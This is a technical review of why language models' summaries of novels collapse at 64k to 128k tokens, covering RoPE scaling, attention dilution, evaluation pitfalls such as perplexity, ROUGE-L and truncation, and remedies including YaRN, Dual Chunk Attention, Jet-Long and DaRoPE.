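| Task and measure | NSA, 8k | NSA, 64k | HiLS, 8k | HiLS, 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact, ranked first | 29% | 10% | 97% | 98% |
| Single fact, in the top eight | 84% | 34% | 97% | 98% |
| Multi-key, ranked first | 32% | 5.5% | 91% | 95.5% |
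| Multi-key, in the top eight | 78.5% | 26.5% | 93.5% | 100% |

Selecting a fixed number of blocks limits how many tokens compete for attention, but the selector still has to choose those blocks from a pool that grows with the text. NSA attends to about the same number of tokens as the text grows, but at 64k most of them are the wrong ones.

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) reports a milder case in models with full attention in a quarter of the layers. Two 0.6-billion-parameter designs, with 256 and 512 coordinates per head, had similar entropy at 32k and 64k, but the 512-coordinate design averaged 41.2 on RULER and the 256-coordinate design averaged 35.5. Scores varied by about 4 to 6 points between training runs, so this difference is less certain than the one between NSA and HiLS.

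A rise in entropy beyond the training length can also be a symptom of rotations unseen in training rather than a separate problem. When Hu and colleagues gave HiLS ordinary RoPE, its entropy changed by 2.37 at 16k, and its retrieval dropped to zero on all three tasks. The number of selected blocks was fixed, so more tokens competing within attention can't have caused this. The unfamiliar rotations had apparently disturbed the attention scores. Dynamic YaRN brought single-fact retrieval back to 100% at that length.

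Removing the position encoding from HiLS caused a different failure. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, this version's average accuracy rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8k but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128k. Over the same period, small networks trained to read a token's position from the model's internal vectors became more accurate. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned position patterns that hold only within 8k. At 64k, the model's selector still placed 96% of the multi-key evidence in the top eight blocks but ranked only 27.5% of it first.

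### Does dilution explain the failed novel summaries?

Dilution explains the *CNNSum* results less well than it explains these retrieval tests. Without rescaling, the fine-tuned Qwen1.5-7B scored 3.1 at 128k. NTK-aware scaling, which changes only the rotations, raised the score to 13.3. It doesn't sharpen attention, and the number of tokens competing for attention stayed the same. If that number had been the main cause of the collapse, the scaling should not have helped so much.

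The Yi-6B results suggest the same. With YaRN, which includes sharpening, the model scored 5.8 at 128k, compared with 9.0 for the version with neither rescaling nor sharpening. Sharpening may still have helped a little, since *CNNSum* didn't test YaRN's rescaling without it.

Zhang, Li and Liu did make that comparison on shorter texts. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for a 16k window, once with YaRN's stretching alone and once with the sharpening added. Adding the sharpening raised the score on government reports from 26.7 to 27.4 and changed scores on two other summarisation tasks by 0.1. The difference may be so small because fine-tuning can teach a model to sharpen its own attention. The texts were also too short to show what happens at 128k.

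Wei and colleagues measured neither entropy nor attention weights, so dilution may still have contributed to the decline before the collapse. A direct test would be to apply logarithmic scaling to the fine-tuned, unscaled Yi-6B at 64k and 128k without further training, as Hu and colleagues did with their HoPE model. If dilution is hurting the model, its summaries should improve.

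## How can a summarisation test reveal collapse and rule out other faults?

In a single-fact retrieval test, the question names the item to look for. To summarise a novel, the model has to identify the important events without such a cue, connect an event in chapter 40 with its cause in chapter 3, and then write several hundred tokens while still following the instruction. A passkey test would also miss most of the failures that Wei and colleagues described, because a five-digit answer ends before a loop could begin.

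*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well retrieval tests predict other abilities. It tested 59 models on seven kinds of task at lengths up to 128k tokens. For 35 instruction-tuned models, it compared the ranking on each test with the ranking on summarisation at 128k, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.72 for finding one planted fact, 0.87 for finding a fact among decoys, and 0.89 for answering questions from a collection of similar Wikipedia passages. The single-fact test had the lowest correlation partly because most models scored close to either 0 or 100 on it, so their scores gave little basis for ranking them.

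A model that scores higher than another on retrieval can score lower on summarisation. At 128k, Llama 3.1 8B outscored Qwen2.5-72B on HELMET's retrieval tasks, 95.2 to 38.4, but scored lower on summarisation, 27.0 to 31.4.

### Low perplexity without a usable summary

Perplexity is an even weaker test. To compute it, the software feeds the model an existing text and records the probability the model gave each actual next token. The model always sees the correct preceding text, so it cannot get stuck in a loop. A perplexity test on a novel also contains no instruction that the model could ignore.

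Perplexity also averages over all tokens, which can hide a model's failure on the few that depend on distant text. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) identify this as the main problem. Suppose that 1% of a novel's tokens depend on distant text, and that a model loses access to that text, so its probability for each of these tokens drops from 0.5 to 0.005. The average loss rises by 0.01 · ln 100, or 0.046, which raises perplexity from 7.00 to 7.33, a change few readers of a results table would notice. LongRoPE2's search avoids this problem by scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text.

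Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a related result for copying strings of zeros and ones. If a model copies one sufficiently long string with high confidence, it must copy some other string wrongly at almost the same perplexity. For example, a model that expects only zeros might receive 999 zeros followed by a one. If it gives each zero a probability of 0.999 and the final one 0.001, its perplexity is 1.008, close to the perfect value of 1, yet it copies the final one as a zero. The team observed the same tendency in a small model trained for copying and in Gemma 3 4B.

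The gap also appears in real models. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), Llama 2 had a perplexity comparable to that of models with much longer windows, although its own window is only 4,096 tokens. The arithmetic tests in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* are another example.

When Lu and colleagues compared extension methods on the same Llama 2 model, lower perplexity generally went with better task scores among methods that kept full attention. Perplexity may therefore be a reasonable way to compare closely related versions of one model within their working range, but it is a poor way to find where that range ends. A sharp rise is a good reason for suspicion, but a model with low perplexity may still be unable to summarise.

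Fang and colleagues propose LongPPL, which computes perplexity only on tokens that depend on distant text. To find them, a reference model predicts each token twice, once from the full text and once from a nearby chunk. LongPPL keeps the tokens that are much easier to predict from the full text, and drops those that remain hard to predict even with it. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that LongPPL is often unstable for texts with fewer than ten such tokens. LongPPL is a better measure of access to distant text, but the model still receives the correct preceding tokens, so the test cannot reveal loops either.

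### How mixed lengths hide a collapse

*CNNSum* keeps its texts in narrow length groups. The older Chinese benchmark CLongEval has a novel-summarisation task whose groups are much wider. Its longest group contains 300 texts of 42,705 to 87,195 tokens, counted with Qwen's tokenizer. Wei and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on both benchmarks. These are the ROUGE-L scores of Qwen1.5-7B after training on 32k sequences:

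| Scaling | CLongEval, longest group | CNNSum, 64k | CNNSum, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 13.4 | 4.1 |
| PI, s = 2 | 15.3 | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| PI, s = 16 | 13.2 | 14.9 | 13.8 |

On CLongEval, the unscaled model looks only slightly worse than the one with s = 2, and better than the one with s = 16. At 128k on *CNNSum*, the unscaled model is useless and the one with s = 16 is the best of the three. The results differ mainly because CLongEval has no texts that long. Its texts average about 63,000 tokens, close to the average in *CNNSum*'s 64k group, and the scores on the two are similar.

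Averaging scores across texts of different lengths can also hide a collapse. Suppose texts are spread evenly between 43,000 and 87,000 tokens, and a model scores 15 on those up to 70,000 tokens and 3 on the rest. Its average is 10.4, which suggests a moderate decline, although no text scored near 10.

Something like this happened to Yi-6B with PI and s = 4, after training on 16k sequences. It scored 15.6 on CLongEval's shortest group and 11.2 on the middle one, whose texts run from about 13,000 to 53,000 tokens. On *CNNSum*, the same model works at 16k but breaks down by 32k. The 11.2 apparently combines results from shorter texts that the model can handle and longer ones that it can't.

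Wei and colleagues plotted a moving median to show the fall in scores within CLongEval's longest group. They sorted the texts by length, took the median score of 15 neighbouring texts, then moved along by one text and repeated. With 300 texts in the group, each window spans about 2,200 tokens on average, so the plot can locate a fall far more precisely than a group average can. Summaries of the shorter texts were much better than those of the longer ones.

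A median can also hide early failures. If five of the 15 summaries in a window are loops, the median still comes from one of the ten normal ones and may hardly move. Plotting the share of broken outputs along the same axis would show these failures.

### What each measure of summary quality misses

ROUGE-L takes little compute and needs no other model, but it counts shared words without regard to meaning. If the reference is "the general did not betray the king" and the summary is "the general did betray the king", the score is 92 out of 100. The score also depends on the summary's length. Wei and colleagues observed that Moonshot-v1, the best-scoring model in their study, wrote much longer summaries than its competitors, which gave it more chances to match the reference.

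It can even miss a collapse. HELMET includes both ROUGE-L and a score from a model judge. On one of its two summarisation datasets, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3, which has a 32k window, got these results:

| Measure | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 14.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| Model judge | 9.2 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Between 32k and 128k, ROUGE-L fell by about a fifth and the judge's score by 98%. On the same dataset at 128k, the tiny Llama 3.2 1B had nearly the same ROUGE-L as GPT-4o (16.4 and 17.0), but their judge scores were 3.1 and 32.9. In *CNNSum*, however, the ROUGE-L scores of collapsed models fell to between 0 and about 6. The difference may be partly because almost any English text shares words like "the" and "of" with an English reference.

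BERTScore is designed to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model turns the words of both texts into vectors, and each word is matched with its closest counterpart in the other text. Wei and colleagues computed BERTScore for the commercial models and found that it added little. For Gemini 1.5 Pro it stayed between 65.1 and 65.4 at all four lengths, while ROUGE-L dropped by about a quarter. They didn't report it for the open models, so *CNNSum* doesn't show whether BERTScore would have detected the broken outputs.

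HELMET's judge, GPT-4o, checks recall and precision against a reference summary, much as in *MMLDSum-LLM*. HELMET combines the two into an F1 score and multiplies it by a fluency rating, which is 0 for incoherent or repetitive text and 1 otherwise. A summary that starts well and then starts repeating itself therefore scores zero, although it may keep much of its word overlap with the reference.

For HELMET's summaries of novels, the judge agreed closely with people. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall. The judge's task is much easier because it compares two short texts and doesn't have to read the novel. But its scores depend on the reference, so a summary loses precision if it mentions a true and important event that the reference leaves out.

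Studies from 2026 give reasons for caution about model judges in general, although they mostly concern texts far shorter than a novel:

- *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges with expert ratings of 320 summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.48 to 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance. For fluency they fell below chance, at −0.42 and −0.11. The summaries were all in lower case, which may have confused the judges, and untrained human raters also did worse than chance.
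- *Averaging Bias* (2026) checked judgements of whether single sentences were faithful to their source, using 492 sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the human annotator on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%.
- In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people preferred human summaries to those of five models in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Model judges agreed on informativeness and faithfulness, but on coherence and conciseness they leaned partly towards the models' summaries.

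The last result matters most for long texts, because a well-written summary can still leave out half of the plot. A judge that gives one overall mark may score that summary highly for its writing. Separate marks for recall and precision show that content is missing.

Human reading is the best way to recognise broken output. A person can see within seconds that a summary is stuck in a loop, and reading also revealed failures in Yi-34B-200K that its steady scores did not show. People are less suited to checking facts, because a reader who hasn't read the novel can't tell whether an event is invented, and reading 128k tokens takes many hours. It therefore makes sense to have people count failures and a judge with a reference measure content.

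A model may also write a good summary from memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries that models write with and without the full text. The same comparison can be used to screen books for the test. If a model can summarise a book from its title alone, that book is unsuitable for testing whether the model reads long inputs. HELMET reduces the problem by replacing the names in its novels.

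### Token counts and truncation

A text described as "128k" may be much longer for the model under test. Wei and colleagues counted how many Chinese characters one token covers on average:

| Tokenizer | Characters per token | Tokens for a text of 172,500 characters |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4 | 1.43 | 121,000 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.38 | 125,000 |
| Yi | 1.34 | 129,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.12 | 154,000 |
| Llama 2, LWM | 0.65 | 265,000 |

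The third column applies these averages to a text as long as a typical excerpt in the 128k group. A poor score for Llama 3.1 in that group is therefore weak evidence of how it performs within its window. HELMET counts all lengths in Llama 2 tokens, so its 128k differs from the 128k in *CNNSum*.

The remedy is to count tokens with each model's own tokenizer and to include the instruction and the summary in the count. The longest excerpt in *CNNSum* has 130,707 Qwen tokens. Adding a 500-token summary takes the total past 131,072 tokens (128k), even before the instruction is counted.

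When an input is too long, some software cuts it without warning. If only the last chapters are lost, the summary is fluent but leaves out the novel's ending. If the instruction came after the novel, it is lost too, and the model receives only a story that breaks off. It may then continue the story, which would look like a failure to follow instructions. Comparing the software's reported token count with one's own would reveal the cut, as would a question about the final chapter.

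Other services reject texts instead. Doubao rejected 8% of the 128k excerpts in *CNNSum* because they were too long. If a service drops the hardest texts, its average score rises, so reports should always give the number of texts scored.

Deliberately cutting documents can also make scores misleading. HELMET shortens its inputs by cutting the end of each document but keeps the reference summary of the whole document. Longer inputs therefore contain more of what the reference covers, and GPT-4o's summarisation score rises from 28.3 at 8k to 43.2 at 128k. This means a flat score can hide a real loss in performance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.5 at 32k and 27.0 at 128k, although it had four times as much text to draw on at 128k.

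### Software that runs out of positions

Software can also cause a failure that looks exactly like a limit of the position encoding. Hugging Face Transformers, a common library for running models, computes rotations for more positions when the input requires them. vLLM, a faster program that Wei and colleagues used, prepares a fixed table of rotations covering only the model's default window, so they had to enlarge the table before they could test longer inputs correctly.

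A fault of this kind should appear right at the default window, whatever the scaling method. One can check for it by running a few texts slightly longer than the window in both programs and comparing the probabilities for the first summary token. Small differences are normal, but a completely different prediction suggests a software fault. The same run can confirm that the intended scaling is on, since some models, such as InternLM2.5, rescale by default.

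### Instructions before or after the novel

The scores for released models in *CNNSum* are averages over two placements of the instruction, before the novel and after it. For some models the placement mattered more than the length:

| Model | Instruction | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | before | 7.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | after | 16.5 | 14.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
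| Yi-1.5-34B-32K | before | 8.8 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 0.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-32K | after | 14.4 | 12.7 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | before | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | after | 6.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | before | 18.5 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | after | 12.4 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

When the instruction came first, Qwen1.5-7B often failed to retain it across the whole novel. Putting the instruction at the end sometimes led Llama 3.1 to repeat the prompt's last sentence.

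Testing a model with the instruction in only one position can be misleading. Qwen2-72B-Instruct loses 58% of its score between 16k and 128k tokens when the instruction comes first, but only 15% when it comes last. Someone who tested only the first position would report a steep decline, while someone who tested only the second would report a mediocre but stable model. Averaging the two results would hide this difference.

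Yi-1.5-34B-32K scores 0.1 at 128k with either placement of the instruction, so placement can't be the reason for its collapse. Fine-tuning allows a stricter check. After training on 16k sequences, Qwen1.5-7B had learned to follow the instruction in either place, scoring 18.4 and 18.1 at 16k, but its scores still collapsed to 3.1 and 2.9 at 128k.

### Rounding errors in the rotations

Models usually compute attention in BFloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only two or three significant digits. RoPE depends on small differences between angles, so rounding can interfere with it. In the common setup, software computes the rotations precisely and then rounds the rotated queries and keys before taking their dot product. The rounding error depends on each token's absolute position and doesn't cancel completely in the dot product.

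In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether attention changes when the same number is added to every position in a text. In theory it should not, because RoPE's scores depend only on distances. Attention did change for Llama 2 7B in BFloat16, but the effect disappeared in the more precise Float32 format. Most of the error came from the first token, and the error grew as they lengthened the text from 64 to 8,192 tokens. Because the first token is usually the attention sink, an error there may matter more than its size suggests.

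They also found signs that this affects performance. They trained Llama 2 7B at 128k on sequences of several documents, with attention confined to each document. In theory, restarting the position count in every document should make no difference, but it consistently improved RULER scores. They call for further research before treating rounding as the proven cause.

Nobody has shown that rounding alone makes summaries collapse. The direct check is to repeat a few failed texts with attention computed in Float32. A check that takes less compute is to shift all positions by 16 and run the texts again. The wording may change slightly in any case, but a working summary should not turn into a loop.

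### Harm from length alone

A model can do worse on a long input even if it finds everything it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the facts and the question in short problems that models normally solve. To check retrieval, they separately asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was about 24 points lower than without filler.

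They then removed the distraction in stages. Replacing the filler with blank spaces helped but didn't restore full performance. Finally, they masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question and the filler merely left a gap in the positions. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no gap | Gap of 7,500 | Gap of 30,000 | Mistral 7B, no gap | Gap of 30,000 |
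|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 82.8 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 35.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Attention dilution can't explain these losses, because the number of tokens competing for attention stayed the same. The larger distance is an obvious possible cause, but large gaps in the positions are also rare in training, which may also have contributed. Distance can't explain all of the losses, because accuracy still dropped by up to 20 points when the team put the blank spaces before the facts, leaving the facts right next to the question.

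Larger commercial models were less sensitive. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points in school mathematics and none in adding numbers, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points in mathematics. These models are from 2024 and early 2025. The main tests end at about 30,000 tokens, so they don't show what happens at 128k.

A useful control is to pad a 16k-token excerpt that the model summarises well with blank spaces to 64k and 128k, which leaves the plot and reference summary unchanged. If the summary breaks, the cause can't be the difficulty of condensing a longer story. If it stays good while real 128k excerpts fail, the amount of text or plot is the more likely problem.

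### A compact protocol

1. **Check the input.** Count tokens with the model's own tokenizer, leave room for the instruction and the summary, and confirm that the software neither cuts the text nor runs out of positions. Exclude books that the model can summarise from memory.
2. **Fix the lengths.** Use narrow groups at 16k, 32k, 64k and 128k, with about 100 texts in each. A further group at 96k helps to locate a fall between the last two.
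3. **Change only the scaling.** Run the same model with and without rescaling, on the same texts, with the same training, decoding and number format.
4. **Place the instruction both before and after the novel.** Keep the two sets of scores separate.
5. **Count broken outputs.** A program can flag summaries that repeat long passages, copy from the novel or stop after one sentence. A person then reads the flagged summaries and a random sample of the others, without knowing which version of the model wrote them.
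6. **Score the content.** Use a model judge with a reference summary, and give recall and precision separately. Report every score by length, together with the share of broken outputs and the number of texts.
7. **Repeat the failures.** At the length where outputs start to break, run the padded short excerpts and a few texts in Float32.

If 20% of the outputs from 100 texts are broken, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the protocol can detect a collapse but not a small difference between two scaling methods. Position encoding is the most likely cause if broken outputs rise steeply within a narrow range of lengths, if this happens with both placements, and if rescaling moves that range.

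## Which remedies hold up at 64k to 128k tokens?

Of the main remedies for collapse, only rescaling followed by fine-tuning has a good result on summaries of 128k-token texts. In *CNNSum* it raised Qwen1.5-7B's score at that length from 3.1 to 13.3. Other remedies have done well at 64k or 128k on retrieval or perplexity, but their developers tested them on shorter summaries or on none. They also differ widely in cost:

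| Remedy | Extra training | Summarisation test |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling fitted to the target length | None, or a few hundred steps | Novels, up to 128k |
| Short texts at random long positions | Under 5,000 examples | None |
| Reusing distances from pretraining | None | Meeting transcripts, up to 16k |
| Leaving slow pairs unrotated | Pretraining from the start | Mixed documents, up to 32k |
| Removing all rotations after pretraining | 2 to 120 billion tokens | Government reports |

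### Fitting the scaling to the model

Changing s or the base is the obvious first thing to try because it takes only a line in a configuration file. The factor s has to bring the target length into the trained range. At 128k tokens, Qwen1.5-7B needed at least s = 4 with position interpolation, while Yi-6B did best with no scaling.

A newer model shows that unnecessary scaling also does harm at greater lengths. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-Long*, extended Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a window of 256k tokens, without any training. These are its average RULER scores:

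| Scaling | 256k | 512k | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 67.2 | 26.8 |
| YaRN | 62.2 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Dynamic NTK | 74.9 | 69.8 | 53.0 |

YaRN's fixed scaling factor lowered the model's score by more than 12 points at 256k, a length the model could already handle. The model also did better without YaRN at 512k, twice its window. YaRN helped only at 1M, where the gain was large. Dynamic NTK avoided the loss at 256k because it adjusts the base to the current input.

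It therefore makes sense to test the unscaled model at the target length before rescaling it. If it fails, a dynamic method is safer than a fixed one for users who also have short inputs. However, the scores behind this advice come from RULER, and *CNNSum* did not compare fixed and dynamic scaling on the same model.

### Training on long sequences

Training on long texts addresses several possible causes of collapse at once, because it exposes the model to large angles, long distances and many competing tokens. However, the computation for full attention grows with the square of the input length, and suitable long texts are scarce. Developers have used from about 100 million to 400 billion tokens for this training.

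Long training sequences don't always contain long texts. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes small models trained on about 10 billion tokens in 64k sequences. Attention cannot cross from one document to the next, and positions restart with each document. This avoids meaningless connections between unrelated texts, but a 64k sequence made of eight 8k documents then doesn't train the model on distances beyond 8k.

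Training at a moderately greater length does not fix every model either. Unscaled Qwen1.5-7B still scored only 4.1 on 128k novels after training on 32k sequences. Combining long training with a changed encoding looks more promising. Wertheimer and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 billion parameters at 128k. Their encoding, which rotates half the coordinates and only at high speed, did better than YaRN on the longer inputs. Adding YaRN-style scaling to it gave better RULER scores than either method alone at every length, which surprised them. They did not test summarisation.

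### Long positions on short texts

*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (Mehta, Yin and Durrett, 2026) trains a model on long positions without using long texts. For each training text, the method randomly draws one position per token from a much larger range, sorts the positions and assigns them to the tokens in order. If an 8k text receives positions from a range of 128k, neighbouring tokens are on average 16 positions apart. YaRN then supplies the rotations for these positions. The range grows during training, for example from 8k to 16k and then 24k. After training, the model uses normal consecutive positions with ordinary YaRN.

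The team trained low-rank corrections on short examples of each task and tested the models on longer ones. In BABILong, the model has to combine three facts scattered through a long text. MRCR asks for one of several similar items from a long conversation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has a 32k window, got these scores:

| Method | BABILong 8k | BABILong 64k | BABILong 128k | MRCR 4k–8k | MRCR 32k–64k | MRCR 64k–128k |
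|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.0 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 38.9 | 16.5 | 5.6 |
| No training, YaRN | 22.0 | 20.0 | 21.3 | 34.6 | 24.2 | 11.4 |
| Fine-tuning without YaRN | 93.1 | 90.2 | 63.0 | 99.8 | 54.5 | 31.7 |
| Fine-tuning with YaRN | 89.5 | 82.3 | 67.2 | 89.1 | 61.9 | 44.1 |
| Randomized YaRN | 93.8 | 90.2 | 83.9 | 96.0 | 72.8 | 68.8 |

Much of the improvement on BABILong comes from learning the task. Before fine-tuning, the model scores only 21 at 8k, so its 18.7 at 128k is weak evidence of a length problem. Ordinary fine-tuning, without YaRN, is a more informative baseline. Randomized YaRN does no better than this baseline at 64k but scores 21 points higher at 128k.

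The training texts for these two tasks had at most 8k tokens, so the model was never trained with more than that competing for attention. The model's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning with YaRN must therefore come from the positions. This is good evidence that unfamiliar positions cause much of the drop at 128k in this model.

The larger Qwen3-14B reached 87.5 on BABILong at 128k and 81.9 on the longest MRCR inputs, compared with 81.6 and 55.1 after ordinary fine-tuning with YaRN. Olmo3-7B also improved on the longest MRCR inputs, but only from 11.9 to 19.5. Growing the range gradually also matters. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the longest MRCR inputs dropped from 68.8 to 58.8, although its score on inputs between 32k and 64k rose slightly.

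Gains on real documents were smaller. LongBench v2 consists of multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing gives 25%. On documents of 64k to 128k tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.9% with ordinary YaRN fine-tuning and 38.5% with Randomized YaRN. Olmo3-7B rose from 35.8% to 41.8%. The team had fine-tuned these models on documents of up to 32k tokens.

Mehta and colleagues did not test summarisation. They also trained and tested their models on the same kind of task, and the MRCR training set had only 60 examples. One could test whether the method prevents Yi-6B's collapse by applying it to the short novel excerpts in *CNNSum*'s training set.

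### Dual Chunk Attention

Another group of methods changes token positions only at inference, so that every distance between tokens falls within the range seen in pretraining. An early example is Dual Chunk Attention (DCA), which Qwen3's developers combined with YaRN. In *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) divide the input into chunks somewhat shorter than the pretraining length, using 3,072 tokens for Llama 2, which was pretrained at 4,096.

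Tokens in the same chunk keep their true distances. When a query attends to a key in an earlier, non-adjacent chunk, DCA places the query at position 4,095 and counts the key's position from the start of the key's chunk. The computed distance is between 1,024 and 4,095, however far apart the tokens are. A separate rule for adjacent chunks preserves the distances between nearby tokens on either side of the boundary.

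The drawback is that two events at the same place in two distant chunks have the same computed distance, so the rotations don't show which came first. This could be a problem with a novel, unless the model can work out the order from the content or the causal mask.

DCA kept perplexity low at 64k and 128k tokens. A version of Llama 2 7B extended to 32k with position interpolation had a perplexity above 100 at 64k. With DCA, its perplexity was 7.59 at 64k and 7.67 at 128k. In models with extended windows, DCA also kept passkey accuracy at 90% up to 192k tokens while running at about the usual speed.

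However, the original Llama 2 7B still failed at long contexts with DCA, even though DCA kept token distances within the range seen in training. Its perplexity rose from 7.89 at 32k to 15.87 at 64k and 96.21 at 128k, while the 70B version's was only 6.12 at 128k. Attention dilution could explain the smaller model's failure, but An and colleagues did not measure it.

Llama 2 7B scored 14.7 with DCA when summarising meeting transcripts cut to 16k tokens, compared with 11.4 for the version that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned with YaRN. Llama 3 8B has a window of 8k tokens, and with DCA its perplexity rose only from 9.04 at 4k tokens to 9.43 at 128k. But when Tang and colleagues later ran RULER on Llama 3 8B with DCA, it scored only 12.3 at 128k.

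### Jet-Long

Jet-Long, which Tang and colleagues published in July 2026, treats near and distant tokens differently. Each query sees the most recent 2,048 tokens at their true distances. For everything further back, groups of G neighbouring tokens share a position:

G = max(1, ⌈l / L⌉)

distant position = ⌊m / G⌋

l is the current input length, L the model's original window and m the token's true position. The first pair of half-brackets rounds up and the second rounds down. With a 32k window and a 128k input, G is 4, so tokens 0 to 3 share position 0 and tokens 4 to 7 share position 1. Each token keeps its own key and value. Distant passages stay in order except within a group, and the model processes inputs of up to 32k exactly as before.

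Like position interpolation, Jet-Long divides positions by a factor, but it rounds the resulting fractions, which never occurred in pretraining, to whole numbers, whose angles did. In a comparison on Qwen3-1.7B with the local window unchanged, rounding scored 7.0 points higher than YaRN-style stretching at 64k and 4.3 points higher at 128k.

Tang and colleagues compared the methods on RULER without training the models. Self-Extend, an older method, also lets tokens share positions but fixes the group size in advance.

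| Method | Qwen3-8B, 64k | Qwen3-8B, 128k | Llama 3 8B, 64k | Llama 3 8B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| YaRN | 64.9 | 56.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Dynamic NTK | 77.6 | 63.6 | 28.9 | 11.6 |
| DCA | 64.6 | 61.1 | 30.3 | 12.3 |
| Self-Extend | 73.7 | 68.5 | 58.3 | 31.9 |
| Jet-Long | 74.9 | 68.9 | 57.6 | 43.9 |

Unscaled Qwen3-8B collapses between 64k and 128k tokens, much as Qwen1.5-7B does on novels. Every method prevents Qwen3-8B's collapse. Dynamic NTK scores best at 64k, while Jet-Long and Self-Extend score about the same at 128k. Llama 3 8B is harder to extend to 128k because that is 16 times its context window. Jet-Long clearly leads there but still scores less than half the possible points.

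The exact local window was essential. Removing it cut Qwen3-8B's RULER score at 64k from 83.2 to 4.9 (in the version without chat training), although only two tokens shared each position at that length. Losing the order of neighbouring tokens can thus ruin a model that hasn't been fine-tuned to handle the change. In *CNNSum*, position interpolation with s = 16 blurred neighbouring positions much more but did little harm on 16k excerpts, presumably because the models had adjusted during fine-tuning.

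Jet-Long processes long inputs at 83% to 88% of the speed of a fast standard program. Text generation with Qwen3-8B was about as fast as usual. If G changes while the model is generating text, the software corrects the rotations of the stored keys but doesn't recompute the keys, so the result is approximate.

The tests covered RULER, question answering and perplexity, but not summarisation. YaRN, Dynamic NTK and Self-Extend each left at least 10% of the answers empty in some long-context runs with Qwen3-1.7B, but Jet-Long did not.

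### Leaving the slow pairs unrotated

*RoPE Is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (Lévy, Videau and colleagues, 2026) tested HoPE, the encoding that rotates only the fast pairs, in 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 4k sequences. At positions between 8k and 16k, perplexity stayed near 19 with HoPE but exceeded 450 with RoPE and a base of 500,000. YaRN did as well as HoPE at those positions, but it raised perplexity within the training length to 19.1, compared with 17.2 to 17.5 for the models without rescaling.

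HoPE is not a complete remedy. Hu and colleagues found that retrieval with HoPE collapsed at 64k until they also sharpened attention. Lévy and colleagues gave their models the codeword for a topic, followed by up to 2,048 unrelated tokens and a wrong codeword, then tested whether the models could recall the right one. In a sample of 200 of the longest prompts, the HoPE model favoured the right codeword over the wrong one only 17% of the time, compared with 78% for RoPE with a base of 500,000.

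Their own method, DaRoPE, gives the slow pairs a new job. It rotates them by a coordinate that the model computes mainly from the token's content:

c = L · σ(w · x + αβ)

Here x is the token's internal vector, and the model learns w and α separately for each head. The term β increases with the token's position, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The coordinate c therefore lies between 0 and the training length L, so the slow pairs stay within their trained angles. With w = 0 and α = 1, c is essentially the token's position, as in ordinary RoPE. With other values of w and α, related tokens can receive similar coordinates even if they are far apart.

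DaRoPE favoured the right codeword in 86% of the same 200 prompts. It may preserve less information about token order in very long texts, because β stops increasing at the training length. For a model trained at 4k, 97% of the tokens in a 128k input would have the same β. The slow pairs could then distinguish those tokens only by content, although the fast pairs would still rotate by true position.

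The largest test compared two models, one using HoPE and the other DaRoPE. Each had 50 billion parameters, with about 2.6 billion active for each token, and was trained on 4k-token sequences. On documents of up to 32k tokens, DaRoPE scored 21.1 and HoPE 14.6 on questions that draw on several documents, but DaRoPE scored slightly lower on summarisation, at 12.0 to HoPE's 12.5. There was no RoPE model of this size, and the main tests stop well short of 64k tokens.

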